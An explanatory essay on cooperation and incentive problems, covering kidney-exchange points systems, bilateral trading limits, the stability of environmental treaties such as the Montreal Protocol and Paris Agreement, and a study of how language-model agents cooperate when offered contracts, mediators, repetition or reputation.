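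A platform cannot offer a hospital cash for submitting an easy-to-match pair, but it can offer one of the hospital's other patients a better chance of a transplant, which serves as a side payment. There are usually many more hard-to-match pairs than the platform can match, so it can favour one hospital's hard-to-match pairs over another's without reducing the total number of transplants.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system. A hospital earns points according to how many extra transplants its pairs and donors make possible, and loses one point whenever one of its patients gets a kidney. The platform awards points only when it uses a pair, since otherwise hospitals could earn them by enrolling people who never intended to take part. An easy pair should earn 1.34 points on average. It has an 80 per cent chance of being used, so it must earn 1.34 / 0.80 = 1.68 points when it is. The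 hospital loses one point for its patient's transplant, leaving a net gain of 0.68 points. The same calculation for a hard pair gives a net loss of 0.86 points.

Once the platform is large enough that doubling the pool roughly doubles the transplants, the extra transplants credited to all the hospitals add up to the platform's total. The Registry had already reached that size. The platform can also see what each hospital enrols, whereas Holmstrom's teams could not see how hard each member worked.

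The platform must still decide how far into debt a hospital may go. A strict limit could block useful transplants, and a loose one would give hospitals little reason to contribute. The platform must also decide what earns credit. *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) describes an earlier credit scheme that makes full reporting a hospital's best choice. That scheme assumes that each pair stays in the pool for only one period and that the platform knows how many pairs each hospital usually receives. Agarwal and colleagues object that the scheme gives the same credit for every pair, however hard it is to match.

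The alternative is to make participation compulsory, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. This could backfire if hospitals still bear the costs of enrolling pairs. Suppose a hospital values each transplant at $50,000 and can match 30 per cent of its pairs internally, while a platform can match half of them. If the hospital is free to choose, it enrols its pairs when enrolment costs less than $10,000 each. If the law bans internal exchanges, it enrols them at any cost up to $25,000 each, but above that it stops arranging exchanges. Ashlagi and Roth note that a hospital could also evade the rule by enrolling every pair but setting the acceptable travel distance to zero, so that the software could match them only with each other.

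### The platforms in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have used a simple version of a points system for years. A hospital that provides an altruistic donor usually gets a kidney for one of its patients who has no donor. After 2014 the Registry began trying a more elaborate system to attract easy-to-match patients and donors, though Agarwal and colleagues did not believe it was based on the extra transplants each patient or donor makes possible.

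The Registry also enrols pairs who are already compatible but want a closer match. Many of these pairs include a type O donor who would otherwise never enter the pool, and the National Kidney Registry (2024) credits compatible pairs with shortening waits for incompatible ones. The Registry arranges about half of all US living-donor transplants for the most highly sensitised patients, according to its *Outcomes Report* (2025).

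By June 2026 the National Kidney Registry had arranged more than 12,000 transplants, according to Donate Life America, a charity that works with it. When its hospital joined the Registry in February, the University of Alabama at Birmingham reported in UAB News (2026) that the network accounted for nearly a third of living-donor kidney transplants in the United States. That would be about 2,000 a year. By the Registry's own count, its share was 17 per cent in 2021. This growth does not prove that hospitals now withhold fewer pairs, because the Registry's totals include compatible pairs and other transplants that are not swaps between incompatible pairs.

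They also include vouchers, which let someone donate now in return for a named person getting priority if they need a kidney later. The donor has to trust the Registry to find that kidney when the time comes. In December 2025, Danielle Ivory, Grace Ashford and Robert Gebeloff of *The New York Times* questioned some of the programme's promises. Their article, quoted in *NKR in the NYT* (2025), a post on Roth's blog, also reported that the Registry had paid millions of dollars to a company owned by its founder.

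### When only the members know their own values

Hospitals can exploit a platform because only they know which pairs they have. The same difficulty arises wherever members have private information, even if they can pay each other freely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the basic result in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). A seller knows what an item costs to supply, a buyer knows what it is worth, and neither knows the other's figure. If it is uncertain whether the item is worth more than it costs, no trading rule can meet all of these conditions:

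- Both parties take part voluntarily.
- They trade whenever the item is worth more than it costs.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A broker could get honest answers by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value, because neither could improve their price by lying. But if the item costs 0.3 and is worth 0.7, the broker collects 0.3 and pays out 0.7, a loss of 0.4 that equals the whole gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no efficient scheme that gets honest answers needs a smaller subsidy. Without a subsidy, the best rule lets the two trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25, which captures 84 per cent of the available gain.

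This qualifies the earlier finding that two parties who can sign a binding contract reach an efficient outcome, because that finding assumed each knew the other's costs and benefits. It also explains why the remedies for kidney exchange are either outside subsidies, which give up the balanced budget, or mandates, which give up voluntary participation.

A larger group helps in kidney exchange, where each kidney goes to one patient and a hospital has many possible partners. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that a larger group makes matters worse for public goods, which everyone shares. Suppose a project costs 1.5 per member and is worth either 1 or 3 to each, with equal probability. Its average value of 2 exceeds the cost, so a large group should almost always go ahead. A member who values it at 1 will pay no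 more than 1. A member who values it at 3 can claim to value it at 1, and in a large group one claim hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. The group therefore cannot collect much more than 1 from anyone. As it grows, the chance that it can carry out the project falls towards zero. This happens even if every member has a veto, so that nobody can refuse to pay and still enjoy the result.

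## Environmental treaties that countries are free to leave

No authority can order or pay countries to join a treaty, in the way a government can order or pay hospitals to enrol their patients in an exchange. A treaty binds only the countries that sign it, and many treaties let them leave. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a country can give notice once the agreement has been in force for three years, and be out a year later. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a notice that the US was withdrawing, quotes this clause. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, regards the lack of a third party to enforce such treaties as their essential feature.

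Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, but the benefits also reach countries that make none. Some treaties have done far better than others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Its members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances that destroy ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Countries also agreed a climate convention in 1992, but the world emits far more greenhouse gas now than it did then.

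### Ten countries that share one atmosphere

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their pollution. Every unit cut, whichever country makes it, is worth 1 to each of the ten. A country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the ten countries cut *Q* units in total, a country's payoff is

*u = Q − q²/2*.

A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than the 1 per unit it gains. All ten do the same, so the total cut is 10 and each country gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten sign a treaty to maximise their joint payoff, each counts the benefit to all ten and cuts 10 units. The total cut is then 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

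A country that leaves this treaty goes back to cutting one unit. The other nine now consider only nine countries' benefits, so they cut 9 units each. The total cut falls to 82 units. The country that left gets 81.5, while the nine that stayed get 41.5 each. In general, each country in a treaty with *k* members cuts *k* units.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
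|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Economists judge a treaty that countries are free to leave by two conditions. It has internal stability if no single member gains by leaving while the rest carry on, and external stability if no single outsider gains by joining. The conditions come from *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, a 1983 study of cartels by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues. Firms outside a cartel can sell at its higher price without holding back their own output, so they get a disproportionate share of the gain. Even so, a stable cartel always exists if there are finitely many firms with the same costs. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the two conditions to environmental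 treaties in 1993, as did Barrett in 1994.

The largest stable treaty among the ten countries has three members. Each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so the treaty is only just stable. Each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5 and would get 14 by joining. A treaty of two is also stable, because a third country would gain nothing by joining.

A larger treaty fails because the cost of membership grows faster than the benefit. A country that leaves a treaty of *k* members cuts *k* − 1 fewer units itself, and each of the *k* − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less. The country therefore loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits but saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. The saving exceeds the loss whenever *k* is more than 3. The total number of countries does not affect this comparison, so the limit would still be three in a world of 200 countries.

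The three-member treaty raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500. The limit on membership depends on the costs and benefits assumed. Ansink and Weikard (2023) note in *Agreeing on public goods or bads* that identical countries cannot sustain a treaty of more than two members when benefits as well as costs are quadratic. Barrett found that a treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would gain little over no cooperation.

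These models also assume that members do what they signed up to do. Economists call the treaties self-enforcing, but McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) find that term misleading in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*. The stability conditions test whether a country wants to be a member, but not whether it would keep its promises if it could break them unnoticed.

### What payments between members can achieve

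Side payments could in principle hold a larger treaty together. Ansink and Weikard set out the test. A coalition *S* can pay all its members to stay only if

*V(S) ≥ Σ Vᵢ(S without i)*,

where *V(S)* is the coalition's total payoff and each term on the right is what one member would get by leaving while the others carried on. Four countries in a treaty have 4 × 14 = 56 to divide. Each could get 15.5 by leaving, so they would need 62. All ten countries have 500 and would need 815. Since the countries are identical, any payment that persuades one to stay gives another a stronger reason to go.

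Carraro and Siniscalco showed that payments can do more if some countries first commit themselves to stay. Suppose three countries do so, and each will accept any deal that leaves it with at least the 11.5 it already has. A fourth country wants 15.5 to join. The four would need 3 × 11.5 + 15.5 = 50 and would have 56, so the three can recruit the fourth and keep the remaining 6. By the same arithmetic, they could pay for a treaty of up to seven members, with nothing left over at seven, but they would do best to stop at five. However, each of the three would rather be one of the countries being paid, and a treaty that anyone can leave gives them no way to commit themselves.

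Payments also work better when members want different things. Ansink and Weikard consider projects that some countries welcome and others fear, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In their example, four countries prefer a shared level of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and each can push the level up or down at a cost. If each acts alone, the first pushes the level down while the third and fourth push it up, and the combined payoff of all four is −2. If all four cooperate, they stop working against each other and the total rises to 0.76.

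Country 2's payoff under full cooperation is 0.76 before any payments, but it could get 0.87 by leaving, so the others have to pay it at least 0.11 to stay, which they can easily afford. Country 4's payoff would fall from −0.53 to −3 if it left, because the other three would then contribute nothing. It would have to pay the full cost of raising the level, and would stop at 2, half the level it wants. Ansink and Weikard find that the grand coalition is stable in their model unless the countries are identical or nearly so. This is encouraging for agreements about deliberately cooling the planet, but less so for agreements to cut emissions, where an outsider usually welcomes what the members do.

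### When one departure ends the treaty

The ten-country calculation assumes that nine countries carry on after one leaves. *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, 1997) instead assumes that if any group leaves, the remaining countries stop cooperating and each pursues its own interest. A country that leaves alone then gets 9.5 instead of 50. Even nine countries that leave together get only 41.5 each, so no group gains by leaving, which means the equal division is in the core.

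They extended the result to countries with different costs and benefits. Under their scheme, each country is compensated for the extra cost of its own emissions cuts, then pays a share of everyone's extra costs in proportion to how much it benefits from a further unit of cuts. A low-lying country with much to lose from climate change would pay a large share, while a country that can cut emissions cheaply would mostly receive money.

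The weakness is that the other nine countries would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. Once a country has left, they can get 41.5 each by carrying on or 9.5 each by giving up. Each would lose 32 by giving up, so a country that expects them to act in their own interest has little reason to fear the threat. It would be more convincing if the nine were likely to break up anyway. By the rule for internal stability, they are, because one of them could leave and get 65.5.

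A country thinking of leaving should therefore ask where the departures would stop, as the firm did in Ray's cartel example. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra applied this reasoning to public goods in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001). In their model, countries can sign binding agreements, and a group that forms early predicts how the rest will organise themselves. Full cooperation then emerges for some numbers of countries but not for others.

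With the costs and benefits used here, eight countries would all cooperate, and each would get a net benefit of 32. A country that stayed out would expect the other seven to split into groups of five and two, which would leave it with 29.5. But if there are ten countries, two of them can sign a separate pact and rely on the other eight to cooperate fully. The pair cut 2 units each and the eight cut 8 units each, for a total of 68. Each member of the pair then gets a net benefit of 66, while each of the eight gets 36.

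The countries' combined payoff is then 420, much closer to 500 than to the 143 of the three-member treaty. The eight stay together because none of them can leave after signing. If one could leave while the other seven kept to the treaty, it would get 53.5 instead of 36. The prospect of further departures can therefore support a large treaty, though not a complete one in this case. Such a treaty also needs a kind of binding agreement that countries cannot easily make.

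### Countries that wait for others to sign

Dixit and Olson's objection to the Coase theorem (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2000) also applies to treaties. Countries that would bargain well together may never join the negotiations.

Suppose the ten countries must decide simultaneously whether to sign. A country gains by signing if exactly one other signs, breaks even if nobody or two others do, and loses if three or more do. In the equilibrium where all ten are equally likely to sign, each signs with probability one eighth. Fewer than two countries sign about 64 per cent of the time, so there is usually no treaty. Although the countries that sign bargain perfectly, so few sign that the average payoff is 10.6, only slightly more than the 9.5 countries get without negotiations.

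This result is too pessimistic as a forecast. Countries negotiate for years and watch each other, so they usually have some idea of what the others will do when they sign. A treaty can also require all ten countries to ratify it before it takes effect, so that each chooses between 50 and 9.5. But if one refuses, the other nine have a strong incentive to drop the requirement and go ahead without that country.

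Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people in this position go ahead. At the University of Amsterdam, they put players into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 points and could keep them or contribute to a common project. Each point contributed gave all four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. The contributor therefore got back less than the point they gave up, but the group as a whole gained.

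Before contributing, each player said whether they were willing to be bound to contribute everything. Those who were willing learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to do so. If they all voted yes, they shared a cost of 2 points and the computer contributed their full 20 points. Anyone who had declined could still contribute nothing. Each version had 44 players, and another 76 played without the option to bind themselves.

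The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the willing players went ahead. If nobody contributed, each player earned 20.

| Players willing to be bound | Member's earnings, return of 0.4 | Outsider's earnings, return of 0.4 | Went ahead, return of 0.4 | Member's earnings, return of 0.65 | Outsider's earnings, return of 0.65 | Went ahead, return of 0.65 |
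|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% | 51.5 | – | 91% |

If players cared only about their own points, three would bind themselves in the first version and two in the second, for the same reason that three countries sign the treaty. Instead, 83 per cent of the agreements in the first version and 68 per cent in the second included all four players. When only three players in the first version were willing to join, they usually refused to go ahead, even though each would have gained 3.3 points. By the last five rounds, groups of four willing players went ahead at least 90 per cent of the time in both versions.

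Giving groups the option to bind themselves raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version and from 12.4 to 14.1 in the second, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Groups in the second version that failed to agree contributed only 8.5 points on average, less than groups that never had the option. Failed negotiations may have soured relations, but the evidence for this is only marginally significant.

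Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of earning less than a free-rider. In the second version, three willing players refused 63 per cent of the time, even though each gave up 18.3 points by doing so. But because one veto could stop an agreement, members voting independently would produce that figure if each voted no only about 28 per cent of the time. The same four people also played together for all 20 rounds, so players could have refused in order to teach the fourth to join next time.

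The results give some support to Chander and Tulkens, since people sometimes carry out a threat that costs them money. But the same behavior may lead governments to reject an incomplete agreement that would have benefited them. Kosfeld and colleagues give the example of Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, who doubted in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, could succeed without the United States.

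### What the Montreal Protocol added

The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol had a great advantage because cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals cost little compared with the harm they prevented. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. A country acting alone in the ten-country model makes only a small part of the cuts that would benefit the group, whereas the United States, the largest economy, had reason to make most of its cuts on its own.

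In the 1980s, poorer countries used little of the ozone-depleting gases that the Montreal Protocol restricted, but they expected to need them for refrigerators and air conditioners. China and India stayed out at first, and their growing demand could have undone much of what the members achieved. The negotiators dealt with this by restricting trade with non-members and by paying poorer countries' extra costs of complying.

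Members may not trade the controlled substances with non-members, or import products from them that contain those substances, such as refrigerators. This removes much of what a country could gain by staying out, because it can neither become a haven for companies that want to escape the rules nor easily import the chemicals it lacks.

In the ten-country model, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty. To cancel that gain, such restrictions by each of the nine remaining members would have to lower the country's payoff by 3.5. At that level, outsiders also have reason to join a smaller treaty, and each one that joins increases the loss for those still outside. If each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by only 1, the treaty stops growing at five members.

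Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so members could be tempted not to punish an outsider. In this case, members' own chemical companies benefited when outsiders' products were kept out, which made the threat easier to believe. The threat's contribution is hard to measure because almost every country joined before the restrictions could do it much harm.

The payments come from the Multilateral Fund, which richer members agreed to set up in 1990. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund covers the extra cost of complying, which the treaty calls the incremental cost. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment for a safer gas costs $1.3 million, the fund can pay the extra $300,000. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to make their first cuts.

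These side payments do little more than satisfy individual rationality. The recipient does not lose by complying, and the donors keep most of the gain. The payments succeed where payments among ten identical countries fail because the cuts were worth far more to the donors than they cost the recipients' factories. The trade restrictions also lower the amount donors have to offer, because they reduce what a recipient could get by staying out.

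The fund's budgets have been modest. According to the Multilateral Fund, members approved $160 million for its first three years, 1991 to 1993, and between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) quotes a meeting report that gives a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. These budgets total $6.2 billion over 36 years, with some money counted twice because unspent funds carry over.

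### A treaty that took on a new problem

Part of the recent money pays for cutting the use of hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which manufacturers adopted to replace many ozone-destroying gases. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. In 2016, members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over the following decades. Richer countries began in 2019 and most poorer ones in 2024, while some hot countries have until 2028 to begin.

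By October 2026, 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. If countries keep to the schedule, the amendment should avoid 0.1°C of warming by 2050 and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The fund had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries. Restrictions on trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment do not begin until 2033, so the remaining 23 still lose little by waiting.

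The cuts depend on honest reporting, but air measurements show higher emissions of HFC-23 than countries report. HFC-23 is an especially powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. In November 2026, members agreed only to encourage the voluntary sharing of measurements and to ask for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They did not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on further steps against illegal trade.

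At the same meeting, they agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, 28 per cent less than in the previous three years. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates thought it too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The large unspent sum suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing holding projects back. But if payments fall well short of the extra costs, poorer members will have to cover the difference or miss their targets.

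### Why nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 had 195 parties in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025). Its size does not refute the model's three-member limit, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In the ten-country model, a treaty that let each country choose its own cut could also have ten members. If each country kept cutting one unit, each would still get 9.5.

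A treaty between these extremes can do better than either, as Michael Finus and Stefan Maus argued in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008). Suppose the ten countries agree that each will cut one unit, plus two ninths of a unit for every other member. With all ten in the treaty, each cuts 3 units and gets 30 − 4.5 = 25.5. If one leaves, the other nine reduce their cuts to 2.78 units each, and the country that left still gets 25.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. The combined payoff with all ten in the treaty is 255, compared with 143 for the three-member treaty that requires as much as possible of its members.

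This arrangement works only because the other members cut less when a country leaves. If the other nine kept cutting 3 units, the country that left would get 27.5. The Paris Agreement has no such rule, so its members have to rely on public pressure and on what each country wants to do anyway.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. The agreement now has 194 parties, unless another country has joined since. The United States is the only country to have left, and it has done so twice (ESG Today, *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*). It is also due to leave the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has announced that it will leave the convention (Carbon Brief, *Q&A* on the withdrawal).

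The other countries have not left, though they would have if a single departure ended cooperation. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new climate plans, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. Countries never adopted the draft. *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a final overall decision.

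The other countries have not made up for the American withdrawal. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, even if countries keep all their promises. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that the programme cited the withdrawal as a cause.

Payments on the Montreal model are much harder to arrange for the climate, because fossil fuels matter to nearly every industry. At the 2024 summit, countries set a goal of raising $300 billion a year for poorer countries by 2035. That annual sum is almost 50 times the Multilateral Fund's total budgets since 1991. Smaller climate funds already struggle to raise money. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for a warmer climate, aims to raise $300 million a year and received pledges of $134.93 million at the 2025 summit, according to IIED's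 *Putting pledges into practice*. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a dispute at the larger Green Climate Fund, where richer countries want more countries to contribute.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed using trade instead. A group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each member would impose on its own emitters. Members would trade with each other as before but put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution came from making the goods. A country would then have to weigh the cost of the carbon price against the cost of the tariff.

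Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without tariffs, no stable group of regions cut emissions by much more than its members would have cut alone. With a carbon price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 per ton even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside.

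Members would also have more reason to impose the tariff than to punish a departure by giving up their own cuts, which would harm them a great deal. A small tariff can benefit a large importer by pushing down the prices that foreign sellers receive.

That depends on outsiders not retaliating, as Nordhaus assumed. A large economy outside the club could put its own tariffs on the club's exports. Members would then lose trade as well, and might prefer to drop the penalty. The risk is greater now that the United States has left the Paris Agreement, since a club without it would have to penalise one of the world's largest markets.

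World trade rules generally forbid tariffs that discriminate between countries in this way, and Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to change them. A uniform tariff would also penalize poor countries that have contributed little to climate change. The Montreal Protocol's members offset its trade restrictions with payments and extra time, and a climate club could do the same. But donors would have to fund the payments, and exempting too many countries would make the tariff ineffective.

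A club is also hard to start with only a few small countries, because they buy too little from outsiders for their tariffs to matter. They would pay for their own emissions cuts without gaining much influence over anyone else. A bloc as large as the European Union could overcome this problem. Since January 2026 its rules have put a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, based on the emissions from making them. Nordhaus had rejected charges of this kind as too weak to get other countries to join, because most of a country's emissions come from things it does not export, such as its own electricity.

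## Language-model agents offered contracts and mediators

Unlike countries, software agents can have an outside authority to enforce their agreements, because the system they run on can carry out a contract automatically. Many agents now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to decide what to do for their owners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents cooperate when doing so reduces their own payoff, and whether contracts and other aids help.

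The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which ran both with and without extended reasoning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones now exist. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and labelled the actions A0 and A1, without words such as "cooperate". Every combination of models played three times.

### Four games in which cooperation is costly

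The simplest game was the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, A's points come first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

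The other three games create similar problems in different ways:

- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of the point it gave. Each player ends up with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- **Trust game.** An investor has already put $1 into a business and decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, while its owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if the investor adds the money and the owner shares. But the owner could keep all 20, so a cautious investor holds back, and each gets 4.
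- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 with 4 earns 6, and the same temptation recurs at every price down to 2. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which for customers amounts to price-fixing.

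Without any aid, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but in the public goods game it kept its point about 80 per cent of the time.

### How a contract changes the prisoner's dilemma

In the contract version, each agent proposed a contract that attached payments to the actions. The agents then voted, and each could approve as many proposals as it liked. The winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it, and the software enforced it.

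Suppose the contract requires a defector to pay the other player 2. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cooperate.

A smaller payment also works. Let the payment be *t*. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases whenever

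*t > 1*,

because the payment then exceeds the 1 point that a player gains by defecting. By the same reasoning, the payment has to exceed 0.5 in the public goods game and 10 in the trust game, where the owner can gain 10 by keeping the money.

Farm A needed side payments to cover its loss from clearing the ditch. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain from mutual cooperation even without payments, so the contract only has to deter defection. If it does, neither player pays anything.

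### How a mediator does it without payments

A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any player who delegates the decision to it. Its full plan is public in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A's points then depend on both players' choices as follows.

| | B delegates | B cooperates by itself | B defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
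| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than any other choice, and it is strictly better if B also delegates. B cannot exploit A's decision to delegate because the mediator keeps A from cooperating alone.

Because a mediator's plan is binding, it could also make farm A's threat credible, to clear the ditch only if both neighbours paid.

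The experiment did not test a case like the ditch, where the others gain by going ahead without one member. In the three-player public goods game, two players who contribute without the third get 1 each, the same as if they had kept their points, so they have no reason to go ahead without a free-rider. The rules also let a single player block a contract by refusing to sign, and the others could not then agree on a smaller one, whereas countries can make a treaty without those that refuse to join.

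### Repetition and reputation

The remaining aids relied on future dealings. In the repeated version, there was an 80 per cent chance after each round that the same players would meet again, and each could see the previous three rounds. If both players cooperate until somebody defects, and defect from then on, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. At 80 per cent there are four later rounds on average, so defecting loses 3 overall. Defecting brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent.

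In the reputation version, partners changed every round, but agents could see what a new partner had done recently. A fuller record also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners, which could in principle help an agent tell whether a partner that defected was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector.

### What the models did

The table gives the average share of the possible gain that the models achieved. Zero per cent is their score if everyone defects, and 100 per cent is their score under full cooperation.

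| Aid | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

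Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition achieved 59 per cent of the gain with fixed partners, 32 per cent when partners changed, and 23 per cent with the fuller record. The extra information seems to have confused the models. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. They defected at least 80 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, which may have spread distrust through the group.

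Contracts did much better than mediators in the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and a single refusal stopped a mediator from cooperating on behalf of the other two agents. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Agents signed winning contracts more reliably and usually found it easy to choose an action afterwards.

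One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with Claude's proposals making cooperation stable 83 per cent of the time and the other models' proposals doing so 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

A signed contract can still hurt a member that misjudges it. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if nobody contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than full cooperation would give, so payments must have moved points between players. Claude's average varied widely between runs, which may be due to a few contracts with very large payments.

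### Selecting the models that earn most

Owners may replace an agent with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and, in each of 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that earned more than average. The models did not learn, so only their shares changed.

Without aids, selection lowered the achieved gain from 7 to 2 per cent, because cooperative agents such as GPT-4o earned less and disappeared. With aids, selection raised the gain to 99 per cent under repetition and to practically 100 per cent with mediators or contracts. Once defection no longer benefits an agent, selection removes the agents that still defect or fail to use the aid. The simulation could not cover reputation because the agents' partners changed.

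### Why a cooperative equilibrium may not be reached

Tewolde and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that contracts and mediators can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. That outcome then becomes an equilibrium itself, in which nobody gains by deviating, even after an unexpected move. Repetition can do the same if future rounds are likely enough, and so can reputation with a full record that reaches back to the first round.

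The proof gives players a cooperative plan and a fallback. With contracts, everyone proposes and signs the same contract, and if it doesn't take effect, they return to the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that refuses to sign therefore gets 1 point instead of 2.

But the fallback is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to refuse to sign, A's signature changes nothing, so A has no reason to sign either. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but agents may not reach it. That is why aids with nearly the same theoretical guarantee could achieve anything from 23 to 80 per cent of the gain.

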